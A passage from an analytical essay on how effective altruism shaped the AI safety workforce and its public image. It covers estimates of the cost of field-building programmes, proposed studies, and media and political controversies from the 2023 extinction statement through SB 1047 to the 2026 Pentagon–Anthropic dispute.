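Founders have the opposite effect, because they create jobs for other people. Apollo Research and Timaeus, which MATS alumni helped found, account for 27 of the roughly 620 technical workers in the 2025 count. If one of the founders would not have entered the field without EA, the formula counts one additional worker when the true number could be ten or more, though it is much closer to one if someone else would soon have started a similar organisation with the same grant. EA's contribution to the size of the workforce therefore depends heavily on a few unusual careers, which a survey of averages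 measures poorly.

### One assumption in a cost-effectiveness model

Funders need to know how much an additional researcher costs, as well as how many researchers there are. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a general model of field-building programmes and applied it to student and professional programmes in two further posts. All three posts appear in the EA Forum index *Building the field of AI safety*. Anyone who models a student programme this way has to make an assumption about what its students would have done without it.

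The estimated cost of each additional researcher depends heavily on how many participants would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a programme costs $200,000 and teaches 100 students, ten of whom become AI safety researchers. If five of the ten would have done so anyway, the programme added five researchers at $40,000 each. If eight would have, it added two at $100,000 each. Changing the assumption about three students makes each additional researcher two and a half times as expensive.

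The effect is so large because the programme's contribution is the number of alumni who entered the field minus the number who would have entered anyway, and a small error matters more the closer those numbers are. This is especially a problem for selective programmes, since many of their alumni would have entered the field without them.

If BlueDot's 2022 course was responsible for 10 careers rather than 20, it cost about £15,000 per career rather than £7,500. BlueDot could not reliably distinguish between 10 and 20 with the kind of survey it ran.

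An estimate of a programme's impact can also include how much sooner people enter the field. Suppose BlueDot's course brought the other 85 people who joined the field into it six months earlier on average, adding about 42 years of work. If the 20 additional recruits each stay for ten years, they add far more, 200 years. But someone who expects AGI within three years would count only 60 years from the 20, so the earlier starts would be worth more than two-thirds as much. Funders who agree about what happened to each programme's students can therefore still favour different programmes because they expect AGI at different times.

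### Studies that would settle more

Whether workers had contact with EA is the easiest question to answer. A researcher with no ties to EA could draw names at random from the staff lists of AI safety organisations and the bylines of safety papers, including those from companies and universities, and pay people to reply. If 300 of the 1,100 workers answered, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, provided those who declined were similar to those who answered. The questionnaire should ask people how they entered the field before it mentions EA. It should also ask separately about EA's ideas, programmes and money, because a single yes-or-no question would not suit someone like a BlueDot graduate who has never read anything about EA.

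Such a survey would still depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. To avoid this, a programme could admit its strongest applicants as usual and choose by lottery among those near the cut-off. After two years, staff would look up the lottery's winners and losers in the same way and compare how many worked in AI safety. The lottery makes the two groups similar apart from chance, so any large difference would be due to the programme.

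Measuring a course's effect by comparing accepted and rejected applicants requires a lot of applicants. Suppose 32% of those admitted entered the field, as in BlueDot's 2022 course, and 26% would have done so without it, which is roughly what its staff believed. A study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. BlueDot had only 450 applicants that year. Comparing the 342 it accepted with the 108 it rejected could detect a gap of about 14 percentage points, but would probably miss a gap of six. SPAR had 6,000 applications in its latest round, which is enough for a proper test if enough of those applicants are close to the cut-off.

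Many leading American universities still have no AI safety group, and organisers who plan to start some could also draw lots to decide which campuses go first. The later campuses would show what happens without a club. The comparison would take years because only a few students at each university ever enter the field, and some students at the later campuses would join online courses in the meantime. Organisers would also have to leave promising campuses without a club for a while, which someone who expects AGI by 2030 would find hard to accept.

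## How the public came to see the AI safety field

Many journalists, investors and politicians have treated AI safety as a branch of EA, though nobody knows what share of the field's workers came through EA.

### Who signed the 2023 statement

Reporters linked AI safety to effective altruism early. In March 2023, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse* traced the field to effective altruists and rationalists who had developed their ideas on online forums and clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area. It called EA "infamous" because of Bankman-Fried.

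That May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction risk, put different people in the news. Its first two signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Others included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, a member of Congress and scientists at several Chinese institutions. Few readers would have associated any of them with EA. They could sign the statement without accepting longtermism or supporting any particular law.

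The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers behind the warning, and presented them as worried about a technology they were building. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a suspicion about the companies' motives rather than EA's.

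The Center for AI Safety still had EA money behind it. Open Philanthropy had given it $5.2 million in late 2022, as Politico later reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The grant helps explain why an organisation existed to collect the signatures, but not why Hinton or Bengio agreed to sign.

A later survey also suggests that concern was common among AI researchers outside the safety field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and fewer than a tenth safety researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. Only a tenth of those contacted replied, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.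 But 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, so many of those who thought researchers should be concerned had evidently not learned the field's standard arguments from an EA group or anyone else.

### The Washington Post at Stanford

In July 2023, The Washington Post published a long report on Stanford's AI safety club, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. The report described the club's links to EA and said that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to fight rogue AI.

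Open Philanthropy's staff agreed that the figure fairly described their total AI spending over eight years, but said that less than 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses. They also said the article's $80,000 a year was for someone organising full-time in an expensive city. One American organiser gave them a typical group budget of about $7,500 for food, books, online services and an annual retreat. The Post had presented $80,000 as a maximum, but its readers could easily have thought the student movement was much more lavish than it was.

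The reporter also spoke to people who thought the field had its priorities wrong. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, said that worries about extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Open Philanthropy replied that both kinds of problem arise when AI systems don't behave as their designers intend, and that few others were working on the more speculative ones. This is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it doesn't address Gebru's complaint about lost attention.

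EA's reputation could also affect the Stanford club, even though the club left the movement's name out of its emails. In January 2023, a decades-old racist message by the philosopher Nick Bostrom became public, and the club stopped giving away his book *Superintelligence*. But interest in AI safety was already spreading beyond EA. Steve Luby, a professor of medicine who taught a class on human extinction, said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI. Stanford's computer science department was also planning a regular class on alignment.

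### Politico and the fellows in Congress

That autumn, Politico investigated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. American law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and Horizon pointed out that other groups did the same.

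Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. However, Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organisation now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

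Politico had good evidence of who paid the congressional fellows, but less evidence of their effect on policy. One senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, made the clearest attempt to influence legislation. He wrote a proposal to license advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND said that the proposal was unfinished and that the think tank's rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions.

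Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy or to Moskovitz, its main donor. Open Philanthropy replied that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", so people with these ties did not all want the same law.

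### OpenAI's board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the six board members had deep ties to EA. The evidence was strong for Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures. It was weaker for Adam D'Angelo, who had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, because these were mostly business connections. Fortune (2023) wrote that "at least two" members had ties to EA.

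OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its board members were effective altruists. The directors may have seen themselves that way, but the statement did not reflect how closely Toner and McCauley had worked with EA organisations.

Many people then attributed the firing to EA. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the early OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla called EA the directors' "religion" and accused them of delaying AI's benefits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, said the crisis showed that voluntary "EA-motivated governance schemes" were fragile.

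Toner gave a different explanation, saying that the board had lost trust in Altman and was not trying to slow the company's work (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Six months later, she gave more detail (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, and said its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her removed.

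Toner had obvious reasons to defend herself, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But she described specific events that anyone at the company could have disputed, while Khosla inferred the directors' motives from their ties to EA. A director who has worked for EA organisations can still fire a chief executive because she thinks he lied to her.

### The fight over SB 1047

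In 2024 the label became part of a fight over California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. It covered only models that used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, called the center "Effective Altruism-based" in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. When someone listed the bill's EA-linked supporters online, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, also reports objections to the bill's contents. Opponents thought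 its standards were vague and feared it would make developers liable for what their customers did with a model and discourage them from releasing models for others to modify.

The bill also had supporters well outside EA, including Hinton and Bengio, the youth organisation Encode Justice and, according to a supporter's account in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Musk's support was not entirely independent of the sponsors, since the center's director advised Musk's AI company. But one opponent was clearly wrong to claim that almost everyone relevant outside EA opposed the bill.

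The label was also a poor guide to who would oppose the bill. Anthropic, which critics often linked to EA, stepped back from supporting it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that summer that such regulation was premature.

The bill's sponsors answered the EA charge by appealing to people who did not share EA's worries. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the center's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding a "terminator" scenario plausible, and mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and the design of biological weapons. Critics saw this as an attempt to disguise a campaign against AI research as national security. They were right that the emphasis had moved away from extinction, but Calvin described the bill accurately, since its text covered weapons and infrastructure.

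Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) said supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. Opponents had raised the bill's association with effective altruism along with many practical objections, so the veto doesn't show how much that association hurt the bill.

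### An accusation from officials, 2025–2026

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, made similar charges from the White House. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that damaged startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

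A month later, Sacks blamed EA's donors for the public's distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which relied on the work of the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and argued that a few donors linked to EA, above all Moskovitz, had given more than $1 billion to such work. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and saw enormous potential in the technology.

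Weiss-Blatt's map is reasonable evidence that a few donors paid for much of the field. As evidence that their money had also changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their media and what their governments say about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the donors' main concern.

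Critics who disagreed about regulation could cite the same donors as evidence of EA's influence. In 2023, critics such as Raji feared that this influence would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies. In 2025, Sacks complained that it was producing too many rules.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used the effective altruism label against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The company wanted two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude model, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). On 27 February 2026, Hegseth said he would have Anthropic designated a risk to the military's supply chain. He accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and called its terms of service "defective altruism".

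Neither exception depended on EA's ideas. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Senator Chris Coons defended both as "commonsense policies", citing the protection of Americans and the need for a human to be able to switch a weapon off. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* called Trump's ban on government use of Anthropic's tools legally dubious. Hegseth seems to have used "effective altruism" to mean little more than a technology company's belief that it knew better than the government.

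### What Anthropic's leaders say about EA

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with EA's terminology and thought EA was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said in the same article that she had met effective altruists at the company but EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* contrasts these remarks with the company's personal connections to EA.

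Those connections are extensive. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety strategy. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Bankman-Fried also invested in the company. An Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board when Politico published its investigation. Askell was once married to William MacAskill.

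None of this proves that the Amodeis call themselves effective altruists in private, and neither has publicly adopted the label. Daniela Amodei elsewhere compared her relationship to EA to sharing some of a political party's ideology without being a member, which seems a fairer description than calling EA outdated. People who had read only the Wired quotations would probably have been surprised that she was married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist.

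Anthropic came to depend much less on EA donors for funding, though Karnofsky's arrival strengthened its connection with EA's leadership. Moskovitz was an important early investor, but in 2023 Amazon was expected to invest up to $4 billion, and by early 2025 investors valued the company at $60 billion. Moskovitz has promised to spend any return on his investment on philanthropy, so Anthropic could also become a source of philanthropic money.

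Other organisations have distanced themselves in different ways. Horizon became a separate legal entity, which changed who employed its fellows but not necessarily who funded them. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving but kept the staff of its community-building team. SB 1047's sponsors changed which dangers they talked about most. People who drop the EA label may have new donors or beliefs, or they may have found that the label made their work harder. One long-standing member described a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety, though this was only his impression.

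### What the public makes of it

All these arguments depend on people knowing what EA is. In the survey that Jeyapragasan cited in 2023, most people who knew of EA had not heard of FTX, so the scandal probably mattered less to the public than to journalists and insiders. The survey predates the OpenAI crisis and Hegseth's attack, which gave people other ways to hear of EA.

Polls on SB 1047 measured support for the bill's contents, so they cannot show whether the EA label does any damage. A popular bill can still lose support when voters learn who is behind it. Semafor reported that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and others had published polls on the bill, while the investor Martin Casado said there was "massive public outcry" against it. As evidence, he linked to several prominent opponents, whose views are little evidence of what ordinary Californians thought.

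Pollsters could test this by describing the same AI safety law to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one of them that EA donors had funded its sponsors. A third group could hear that Hinton and Bengio supported it. If the answers hardly differed, organisations would have little reason to hide their EA history from voters. They might still worry about legislators and their staff, who are much more likely to have read Politico or followed Sacks.

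### From "effective altruists" to "doomers"

By 2026, critics often used "doomer" where they might once have said "effective altruist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on influencers who warn about AI. The reporters still looked into the funding, and asked Coefficient Giving and Tallinn for comment. They also reported that Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, had blamed "doomers" for a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI.

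The label "doomer" covers people with no connection to EA and leaves out EA's work on malaria and farm animals. It therefore fits opponents of AI development better than "EA" did, but it lumps together people who want safety tests, people who want AI companies to stop, and someone accused of a violent crime.

Some journalists still write about EA itself. The same month, 34th Street Magazine, a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, reported on the revival of the university's EA club. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes a first meeting with cheap pizza and a president struggling with his slides, and introduces college-age effective altruists as people determined to rescue humanity from AI. At least on that campus, a reporter could still treat AI safety as EA's main cause.

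In 2023 Semafor's reporter described the entire AI safety field as "interwoven" with EA. By late 2026, employees of AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and company leaders had called for slower development. EA alone is a poor explanation for the letter, because people who build AI systems have their own reasons to worry about them, and often a financial interest in building them faster. Reporters can still find EA connections at these companies, starting with Karnofsky at Anthropic. But critics can now dismiss the warning without mentioning EA, by repeating Sacks's 2025 accusation that the companies want rules that protect them from competitors.
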